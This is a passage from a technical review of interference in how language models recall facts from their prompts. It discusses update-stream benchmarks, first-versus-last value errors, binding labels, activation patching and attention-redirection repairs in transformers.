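The experiments of Zeng and colleagues don't rule out that the state also holds the facts. Both prompts always contained the same list, so if the state stored all eight pairs, copying it from one prompt to the other would have replaced them with identical pairs. A better test would use two prompts with the same question but different values in the list. If copying the state changed the answer to the other prompt's value, the state would hold facts that the model uses. The test would also check the conclusion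 of Afendulev and colleagues that a hybrid model's state doesn't work as a lookup table.

If that is right, we can't use the recall law to predict how many facts a hybrid model will remember, because it describes the limit of a memory that the model doesn't use for facts. Crosstalk in the state could still cause errors. If the state carries a blend of "Ruth" and "Omar" to the end of the prompt, the softmax layer may match Omar's entry and return only his locker colour. The wrong answer would then look like a failure of softmax attention, and we could trace it to the fixed-size memory only by patching the query.

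## Interference in the answers of large language models

Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' computers, so outside researchers can't patch their activations or read their keys. They can still choose the prompts and study the answers, which is enough to test two of the account's predictions for softmax attention. The first is that most wrong answers are other values from the prompt, and the second is that similar facts cause more errors than unrelated text.

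Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues reported an early example of interference in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024). GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When they put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the prompt, it answered "Chicago". They called this context hijacking and also found it in Gemma and LLaMA-2. In this test the right answer comes from the trained weights, so long-term memory competes with the prompt. Later studies put both the right answer and its competitors in the prompt.

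### A stream of updates

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gave models a list of values for 46 categories in mixed order, such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock", and asked for the current value of every category. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. The test covered about 35 models, with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. With 400 values per category, nearly all the medium-sized models scored 0 percent, while the largest ones stayed relatively accurate. Wang and Sun's project page reports that GPT-4.1 scored 100 percent with 2 values, 82 percent with 12 and 25 percent with 400. According to *PI-LLM Bench*, the page that hosts the test data, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also decline, while people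 score above 99 percent.

Competition between similar keys can produce a curve of this shape. If the current value's attention score is 4 higher than that of each old value, it gets 98 percent of the attention with one old value, 83 percent with 11, and 12 percent with 399. But a model that always chose the value with the largest share would still answer correctly, because the 399 old values split the rest evenly. It would make an error only if an old value outscored the current one, which becomes more likely as the list grows if the scores vary at random.

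Most wrong answers were old values of the right category. They came from just before the current value when there were few updates, and from further back when there were more. At the highest loads, many were among the first few values, and models also gave more answers that had never appeared in the prompt, which the account doesn't predict for softmax attention.

To separate the effects of interference and length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right with two categories but right less than 5 percent of the time with 46. They conclude that the categories compete for a limited resource. The memory account doesn't predict this drop in accuracy, because each category has the same number of old values however many the question covers. The drop may come from writing a long answer,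 or from the instructions, which named the categories before the stream began and could have changed how the model processed it.

Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining words together. With 20 updates, no model got more than 40 percent of the ten-word values right, and accuracy on forty-word values was close to zero for most models. They attribute the low accuracy to the same limited resource, but copying errors could explain it. A model that copied each word correctly 91 percent of the time would get 39 percent of ten-word values right and 2 percent of forty-word values.

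The order of the updates also mattered. When the prompt listed all of one category's values before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped almost to zero, possibly because every category has the same layout in this order and all 46 reach their limit at the same number of updates. In mixed order, the distance between the current value and earlier ones varies by category, which would make the decline gradual.

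Telling the model to forget a category's earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors clustered just before the instruction. This fits how the key-value cache works. The model computes the old keys before it processes the instruction, so the instruction can affect only the query and later entries.

Wang and Sun got better results by interrupting the updates with a fake exchange, a question about the current values followed by a made-up reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash was then as accurate with 150 updates as it normally was with 30 to 45. Perhaps the entries after the exchange had keys that marked them as part of a new task.

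*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the errors to attention having "no mechanism for selective inhibition". This claim is too strong, because a low attention score does suppress an entry. The errors more likely occur because old and current entries for the same category get similar scores.

Reasoning before answering helped in only one of four pairs of models. In a later version of the paper, Wang and Sun report the same decline in reasoning models with an unlimited budget.

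### First values and last values

Wang and Sun tested only proactive interference, in which earlier items disturb recall of later ones. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare it with retroactive interference. They used the same stream to ask for either the first or the last value of each category. With 3 values per category, 39 models averaged about 94 percent on both questions. With 300, the models averaged 25 percent on first values and 3 percent on last values.

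Chattaraj and Raj combine each model's accuracy over all loads into one score, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last values. The average gap was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps, which is a very large effect.

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
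| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

In comparable experiments with people, new learning usually disrupts old memories more than the reverse, although long practice with the old material can change this. Chattaraj and Raj did not test people, so the contrast with language models depends on older experiments that used different materials.

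The design also made first values easier to find. All 46 were together at the start of the stream, whereas random mixing would typically spread the last values over about the final 200 entries. A model could answer the first-value question by copying from the opening lines, without matching keys against hundreds of competing entries. The result may therefore partly reflect where the answers were in the stream.

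Fifty-six percent of the wrong answers about last values were other values from the same category, and only 0.2 percent had never appeared in the prompt. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their update task, where 331 of 333 failures returned an old value. Both results fit the prediction that softmax attention returns a competing stored value.

Another 42 percent of the failures on last values contained no value for the category. Competition doesn't explain these well, since a read that picks the wrong entry should still return something. These missing values may also distort some scores. The 22.0 for o1 is what a model would get if it answered perfectly with 3 values per category and got nothing right with 10 or more. Answers that broke off or never appeared could cause such a sudden drop. Wang and Sun had to limit their own tests of reasoning models because the models used up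 their output while reasoning.

Chattaraj and Raj also scored the wrong values by their position in the category, from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last. With three values per category, the average was 0.72 for questions about first values and 0.12 for questions about last values. Much of this difference follows from the design. A wrong answer about the first value can only be the second or third, which average 0.75, while one about the last value can only be the first or second, which average 0.25. Only the 0.12 therefore indicates a preference for the earliest value.

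They found that larger models were better at recalling first values but not last values, and suggested that the two kinds of interference involve different mechanisms. Their estimates of model size are too rough to support this. For example, they list GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-5.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached 91 percent of the maximum score on last values, so a strong model can largely avoid the failure on this test. The seven Claude models, including the small ones, had the seven highest last-value scores, which suggests that training or design matters more than size.

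The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the scores may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Guo and colleagues reported in September 2026 that frontier models still make old-value errors when the updates are complex.

### What could favour the first value

Suppose a layer stores ten different values, one after another, under exactly the same key and without any information about position. The write rule then determines how much of the read comes from the first value and how much from the last:

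| Memory | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Additive rule, decay factor 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Delta rule, write strength 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| One softmax layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

None of these memories favours the first value. The additive rule computes a sum, which is the same in any order, and softmax attention gives identical keys identical weights. Decay and the delta rule favour the newest value.

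A delta-rule layer could favour the first value for a key if it wrote later values for that key more weakly. An earlier layer would have to detect the repeated key, as Boesch and Wee proposed for their models that learned to keep old values. In softmax attention, position codes can make the scores favour either end of the list.

Stacked softmax layers can favour early items even without position codes, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Chattaraj and Raj suggest this as the reason for their result. To see how it could work, suppose the first layer replaces each value with the average of all values so far, and the second layer averages the results. The weight of value $i$ among $n$ values is then

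$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=i}^{n}\frac{1}{t}.$$

With ten values, the first gets a weight of 0.29 and the last gets 0.01. If skip connections keep half of each original value, the weights are about 0.20 and 0.06. Real attention heads don't attend this evenly, so the calculation shows only that an advantage for earlier values is possible.

All the models in the comparison were transformers. A pure delta-rule model would be useful to add, because it should recall last values better than first ones unless it learned during training to preserve old values.

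### Facts with similar meanings

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, argue that an associative memory becomes unreliable when the stored facts have similar meanings. They stored facts such as "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?" in a single matrix, using the additive rule with slight decay. The keys were sentence embeddings, vectors from a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, and their average cosine similarity was about 0.7. Accuracy fell from 40 percent with 5 facts to 5 percent with 20.

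The errors must depend on uneven overlaps between keys, or on values that repeat or resemble each other, because a high average overlap can't fully explain them. If every pair of keys had a cosine of exactly 0.7 and all the values were unrelated, the right value would have a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0.7, so the closest match would still be right. Subtracting the average key helped a lot in the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and it might help here too.

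Zahn and colleagues also tested a softmax memory on facts from Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell from 97 percent with 100 facts to 10.5 percent with 1,000. A search for the single closest embedding still found the right fact 88 percent of the time. The keys were therefore distinct enough for most questions, and the softmax was probably not sharp enough to select one of them. These results don't support their conclusion that overlapping keys make the failure unavoidable.

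In their own tests, which support the same conclusion, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini each recalled all 20 facts from a prompt. These models compute their own keys, and training may have separated the keys of facts that a sentence embedding would place close together. But the tests were easy and don't show what happens with thousands of similar facts.

A word's resemblance to the rest of the vocabulary might also cause interference. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of tokens many times in a prompt and measured how the similarity of their final-layer vectors changed. They tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. After the models had learned the pairs, the vectors of moderately similar tokens moved apart, and they did so more when the second token's vector resembled those of many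 other tokens.

This shows that the wider vocabulary affects how a model represents a pair, but not that it causes recall errors. Kolling and colleagues measured the final vectors, which aren't the keys of any attention layer. They also found that Llama 2 7B became less accurate after about 40 repetitions of the same pair. Competition between stored pairs doesn't explain this, because each repetition adds another copy of the right answer.

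### Length and position as rival explanations

Longer prompts usually contain more competing facts, so researchers have to vary length and competition separately. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in prompts of fixed length and changed only the surrounding text. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens. With sentences of the same form about various nouns, including the river, its accuracy was between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 tokens and above.

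Most of the drop in scores came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models scored 97 to 100 percent without such a sentence and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. Sentences of the same form about other nouns had little effect, as we would expect if the keys distinguish the nouns.

However, the prompt doesn't indicate which of the river's codes is correct. A model that gave every code equal probability would lose 0.69 nats (units of the natural log of the right answer's probability) with one rival code and 1.95 with six. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one rival and 3.45 with six or more. So a large part of the loss may reflect an ambiguous question rather than a memory error. The update stream avoids this ambiguity because its question is about the latest value.

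*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that longer input by itself lowers performance. Performance in mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. One of its tests hid the extra tokens from attention but kept their positions. Liu found that hiding neutral text in this way lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible didn't lower it. Hiding the text leaves a gap in the positions that models don't encounter in training, and this gap may cause the drop.

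Length can still matter for tasks other than retrieval. When Liu added 4,096 tokens of visible blank space to multiple-choice questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 59 to 36 percent.

Models can also be less reliable at finding facts in the middle of a long text than near either end, an effect called "lost in the middle". This can't easily explain the update-stream results, since the current values are near the end. Zahn and colleagues found no effect of position in prompts with 50 facts. But position may affect which entry a model retrieves when several match the query about equally well, so a test without competing entries could miss its influence.

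Another result is hard to explain if the model looks up each answer separately. With 200 or more values per category, Chattaraj and Raj found that a model's accuracy on last values was often above 85 percent for one stream and below 5 percent for the next. If a model looked up each of the 46 categories independently with a 50 percent chance of success, nearly all its scores would lie between 35 and 65 percent. Chattaraj and Raj attribute these jumps to attention settling on either early or recent values. Something must also make the 46 answers right or wrong together, such as a shared strategy for reading the list or a failure to produce the answer in the required form.

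We can't tell from the answers alone which of these happened, or whether a single old-value error came from a poor key, a wrong query or the position of the old entry. To find out, researchers have to change the keys, values and queries inside a model.

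## Interventions inside pretrained transformers

In the locker example, we have so far assumed that a layer stores "red" under a key related to Ruth. A pretrained transformer could use a different key, such as the fact's place in the list. Patching can distinguish these possibilities and test whether an old-value error comes from the keys, the values or the query.

### Labels that link names to facts

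Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model has to keep track of which country belongs to which person, a problem that researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a label and adds it, as a vector, to both members of the pair. For the $k$-th pair, with name $e$ and country $a$, the activations are then

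$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad\text{and}\quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same label as Bob.

They tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Averaging the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over many prompts cancels the countries and leaves the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps the labels without changing the countries. The model then matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and its accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less. Swapping the names' labels as well restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

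Swapping the position codes of the two names also changed very little, so the label isn't simply a token's location in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the labels lie in a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes order, such as first, second or third.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* how these labels can work as keys and queries. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In their account, one copy of the order label sits next to the drink and forms the key. Another copy reaches the last token of the question and forms the query, and the read then retrieves the drink.

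They tested this with pairs of stories that had different drinks and listed the characters in the opposite order. In one pair, the right answers were "coffee" and "tea". When they patched the last token's vector from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the "coffee" story. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea". The vector first carried an address, which the model looked up in whichever story it was processing, and later carried the content retrieved from that address. Copying an answer can't explain "beer", because it was the right answer to neither question. This is strong evidence that a large transformer reads by address, although the stories had only two characters and two objects.

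Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, transferred an address between unrelated lists of facts. Zhou measured the average change in the last token's vector when the question switches from one fact to another, then added this change to the last token's vector in a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the content of the targeted fact in 84 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36 percent. Adding random directions instead almost never worked. The address depends on the fact's position rather than the name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of such cases, the vector was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position.

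### Position, name or pointer

Order alone is not enough in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine three ways of locating an entry. The positional mechanism uses the pair's place in the list, the lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's own token.

To separate them, the researchers needed a patch for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. They used two prompts with four pairs each:

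| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The experiment copied the last token's vector from the source run, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the original run. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector carries "second pair", "ale" if it carries "Ann", and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

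A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the list. The vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea, so a query about tea has nothing to match there. But the token "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". The model first retrieves this pointer, then uses it as the query for a second read.

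Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the answer in the source prompt was a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod". The patched model did not output "cod", but it did when the researchers patched one layer later, after retrieval. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer rather than the answer. In the second experiment, the researchers blocked the question's "tea" from attending to the "tea" in the list, and accuracy fell to 6 percent. For questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, accuracy was still 90 percent when they blocked the question word's attention to the whole list.

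Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, but tested only two of these models on all ten of their tasks. In a list of 20 groups, position consistently determined the answer almost entirely for the first and last groups but explained only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. In these middle groups, the lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when it was the first.

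Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the patched position. To describe this blur, the researchers fitted a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and the other two terms each favour a single group. The width $\sigma$ and the weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ all depend on the place in the list.

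The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical. Replacing the bell curve with a single sharp position lowered this to 0.85. A model that used only a sharp position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

The 0.95 is the paper's "95% agreement". It is computed from probabilities averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers. The formula has 44 fitted parameters, but the researchers evaluated it on combinations of positions they had not used for fitting. It did nearly as well on a second task and with Qwen2.5-7B.

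### Are confusions between neighbours crosstalk?

If the labels for the ninth and tenth groups are similar, a query for the ninth will partly match the tenth. That would be crosstalk, and the model should confuse neighbouring groups most often.

The most direct evidence comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who replaced the model's own labels on two pairs with ones they chose. Accuracy was high when the two labels were very different, but near 50 percent when they were similar, as if the model were guessing between the pairs. Only the labels changed, so their similarity must have caused the confusion.

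Gur-Arieh and colleagues found natural labels that overlap in this way. Probes easily identified the first and last groups but often confused the middle ones, and the confusion grew with the number of groups. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of the 20-group list made little difference, so length wasn't the main cause.

A noisy query could produce the same errors even if the keys were perfectly distinct, though. Zhou analyses this case. Suppose the model reads the fact whose address is nearest to the query, the query has random noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction, and the nearest wrong address is at distance $d$. The probability of reading the right fact is then at most

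$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

which is 98 percent for $d = 4\sigma$, 84 percent for $d = 2\sigma$ and 69 percent for $d = \sigma$. Zhou found that the addresses of later facts crowd together, which makes $d$ smaller, and offers this as an explanation for the blur.

Crosstalk would spread the attention of a single read over several neighbours, while a noisy query could leave each read sharp but sometimes on the wrong neighbour. Both produce the same bell curve after averaging over prompts, so researchers would have to look at the attention weights in individual prompts to tell them apart. The probes detected overlap both at the tokens in the list, which supply the keys, and at the last token, which supplies the query, so both causes may contribute.

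Inferring capacity from geometry alone is also risky. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs each of 30 open models could recall before accuracy fell halfway to chance. Capacity ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24, the most they could test. For Pythia models, it stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the geometry of the models' representations, but concluded that these comparisons don't establish a mechanism.

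The blur in position need not cause many errors in ordinary prompts, where the three mechanisms normally point to the same group. It appears when a patch makes them disagree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the answer those two pointed to, so a sharp match on the name can compensate for a vague position.

This compensation should fail when a fact changes. If Ruth's locker was red and is now white, her name matches both entries equally well, and only information about their order can distinguish them.

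### Dialogues in which preferences change

A transformer can't rewrite an old entry in its cache. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which objects swap places. They propose that the model stores compact information about the swap and applies it only when it retrieves an answer, instead of building a full updated list. If so, a correct answer about a changed fact depends heavily on the final retrieval step.

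Guo and colleagues studied what goes wrong in such cases with a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). They began with a simple task that reassigns a variable several times among unrelated lines. In 20-line prompts, Qwen2.5-7B got 91 percent right with two old values and 51 percent with eight. In 80-line prompts, those figures fell to 70 and 38 percent. The model was nearly perfect at both lengths when no variable changed.

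Of the 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. With eight old values, the model gave the most recent one in 44 percent of these errors, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance, and it never gave the first. In the 39-model comparison by Chattaraj and Raj, errors about last values leaned toward the earliest values instead, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task.

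The main part of CICM is 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals or ways of learning. In half of them, shortly before the question, the user mentions an old preference as something they are "still thinking about". Qwen2.5-7B answered 85 percent of these dialogues with an old preference. But a person could reasonably take the remark to mean that the user had changed their mind back. When Guo and colleagues reworded it to make clear that the preference was out of date, Qwen's rate fell to 26 percent and GPT-4o's fell from 19 percent to zero.

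The ambiguity doesn't explain all of the old-value answers. In another test, every dialogue labelled the old preference as outdated, and only the position of that remark changed. Moving it closer to the question raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value from 15 to 37 percent. Still, the probing and repair experiments on CICM used the original, ambiguous wording, so some of their "failures" may be defensible readings of the dialogue.

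### A readable value that the model doesn't choose

Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the final layer's vector at the last token to identify the current preference among 21 candidates. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3 to 6 percent.

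In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the current value was available, but it is less certain that it was accessible to the model. The probe learned its own way of reading the vector, and it may have relied on cues that distinguish current from old values in these dialogues, even if the model never uses them.

The value was easier to read in some models than in others. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 right after the update to 0.35 at the final question. With shuffled labels, the probability was at most about 0.22.

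Attention also shifted toward old values, an effect the researchers call attention drift. They measured the share of attention on old values, out of the total on old and current values, averaged over all heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.2 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 2.8. The measure therefore separates failures from correct answers in Qwen but not in Llama, where averaging over all heads may hide a change in the few that affect the answer.

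In a broader comparison, they matched prompts containing an update with prompts of the same length that had no conflicting value. The update shifted attention toward the old value in all five models with reliable controls, even when the model answered correctly. Some drift is therefore normal in these models and doesn't by itself explain an error.

### Replacing keys and removing heads

To find out which parts of the computation cause the error, Guo and colleagues used the paired prompts described earlier, in which the old values belong to other variables in the successful version. They replaced one component at a time in 120 failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the recovery $R$, where 100 fully restores the current value's lead:

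| Component replaced | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Vectors in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Vectors in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2 |
| Key of the current value | −21.3 |
| Keys of all values of the variable | 11.1 |
| Query at the last token | 11.2 |

Replacing the old keys restored about half the lead, as expected if old entries win because they match the question too well. Replacing the query helped much less. The high figure for late layers is less informative, since their vectors may already contain the finished answer.

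Replacing the current value's key made the error worse, which the memory account didn't predict. The error may have grown because this key normally indicates that the value replaced an earlier one. In the successful prompt, the variable has only one value, so its key would lack that information.

The tests with random controls used Pythia-160M, which has only 144 heads. Heads that promoted old values were identified on one set of examples and removed on others. Removing them corrected 38 percent of the old-value errors, compared with an average of 9 percent for random heads from the same layers. However, some of the random sets corrected nearly 30 percent. Removing the heads that favoured the current value caused hardly more errors than removing random ones.

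One head shows the mechanism more clearly. It scored the current value 1.86 above the strongest old value when the model answered correctly, and 6.31 below it when the model failed. The effect of the stored value, measured separately from attention, barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.18. Replacing selected inputs to this head's keys restored 75 percent of the lead in the answer, while replacing random inputs from the same layers restored 6 percent. This fits the prediction that the fault lies in the keys and not in the stored values, although the evidence about the values comes from a measurement and not a patch.

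Repairing a key early doesn't always prevent the error. Replacing the current value's key with one from a successful run corrected 93 percent of Pythia's failures when the question came right after the update. It corrected only 9 percent when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. The memory account can explain the drop. The repaired entry stays in the cache, but the later mention adds a new entry for the old value, which the repair doesn't affect.

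### Why the newest value doesn't automatically win

The earlier formula for rotary position codes implied that a newer value need not outscore an older one with an otherwise identical key. Guo and colleagues rewrite that formula to show what the outcome depends on:

$$s_c - s_o = \sum_b A_b \sin(\psi_b + \theta_b m), \qquad A_b = 2 w_b \sin(\theta_b \delta / 2).$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance in the text between the two values, and $m$ is the distance from the question to their midpoint. When $\delta$ is small, $A_b$ is small for all but the fastest-rotating components, so position does little to separate the two values.

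The sign depends on $m$. In an example with one component that repeats every 10 tokens, the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1 when it is 1 token before the question and the old value is 5 tokens before it. If both values are 5 tokens further away, the odds favour the old value by 6 to 1, although their order is the same.

Real heads combine many components, and a model can learn to track order in other ways, as the order labels show. The formula therefore explains why old-value errors are possible but doesn't predict how often they occur. Guo and colleagues didn't isolate how much position codes contributed to the scores they measured.

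### Repairing answers by redirecting attention

If the current value is intact and the error occurs when the model reads it, directing more attention to that value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a number $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value and subtracting it from those of old values, which multiplies the ratio of current-value to old-value attention by $e^{2\beta}$. They changed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, in 8 to 32 selected heads.

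For five models, they adjusted $\beta$ to each prompt. It was just large enough to give the current value about 55 times as much attention as the old values (7 times for Mistral), up to a maximum of $\beta = 8$. For two others, they used the same $\beta$ for every prompt. As a comparison, they inserted a written reminder of the current value before the question:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With redirected attention (%) | With reminder (%) | Old-value errors corrected |
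|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed $\beta$ | 38 | 69 | 88 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed $\beta$ | 41 | 42 | 99 | 13 of 491 |

The method preserved at least 98 percent of the answers that were already right. Directing attention to random positions changed accuracy by less than one point, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy in every model. In the first five models, the selected heads worked far better than random ones. These results confirm the prediction that reweighting often repairs a wrong answer, and show that the stored value was good enough to use.

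The results for the two models with a fixed $\beta$ are harder to interpret. The $\beta$ of 8 used for Qwen2.5-7B should have almost eliminated the old values' relative share of attention in the selected heads, but more than half of the errors remained, so the old value probably reached the answer through other heads. The researchers changed only eight heads in each of these models and chose them by different methods than in the other five. The poor result for Qwen2.5-14B may come from the choice of heads, from too small a $\beta$, or from a different cause of error. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, redirecting attention through selected heads worked no better than redirecting it through random heads.

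The repair also depends on knowing the right answer. A program that follows the dialogue's fixed patterns finds the current value and determines where the method directs attention. The same program could answer the question, so the experiment tests the mechanism but is not yet a practical remedy. When a program can find the current value, a reminder is simpler, and it worked better in all three Qwen models and in Mistral.

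A successful repair doesn't prove that misdirected attention caused the original error. If a model misidentified which preference was current, forcing its attention onto the correct one would also fix the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, redirecting attention corrected 85 percent of old-value errors, even though the model's average attention was about the same in failures and successes.

### Long logs and stronger models

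Guo and colleagues intervened only in models with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models handle simple updates much better. When the researchers gave a variable 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 prompts, even with brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

More complicated histories still caused errors in 2026. The researchers wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations on 16 slots, where each valid operation cycled the contents of two to four slots. The models had to name the item in one slot at the end of the log without running code. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the length limit without giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

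All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but almost any wrong answer would. There are only 16 items, and a slot's contents probably change hundreds of times, so nearly every item will have been there at some point. The pattern is therefore little evidence that Opus makes the old-value errors seen in smaller models.

The task also requires much more than a lookup. The log doesn't list the final contents, so the model has to trace an item through a long chain of moves. In one failure, Opus traced 210 moves backward correctly and then followed the wrong slot. A model with 99.7 percent accuracy per move would get a chain of 250 moves right only 47 percent of the time. A single faulty read or reasoning mistake could break the chain, and the answers don't show which occurred.

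The length of the chain seems to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on all four pilot logs but answered all four correctly when the researchers inserted a list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations.
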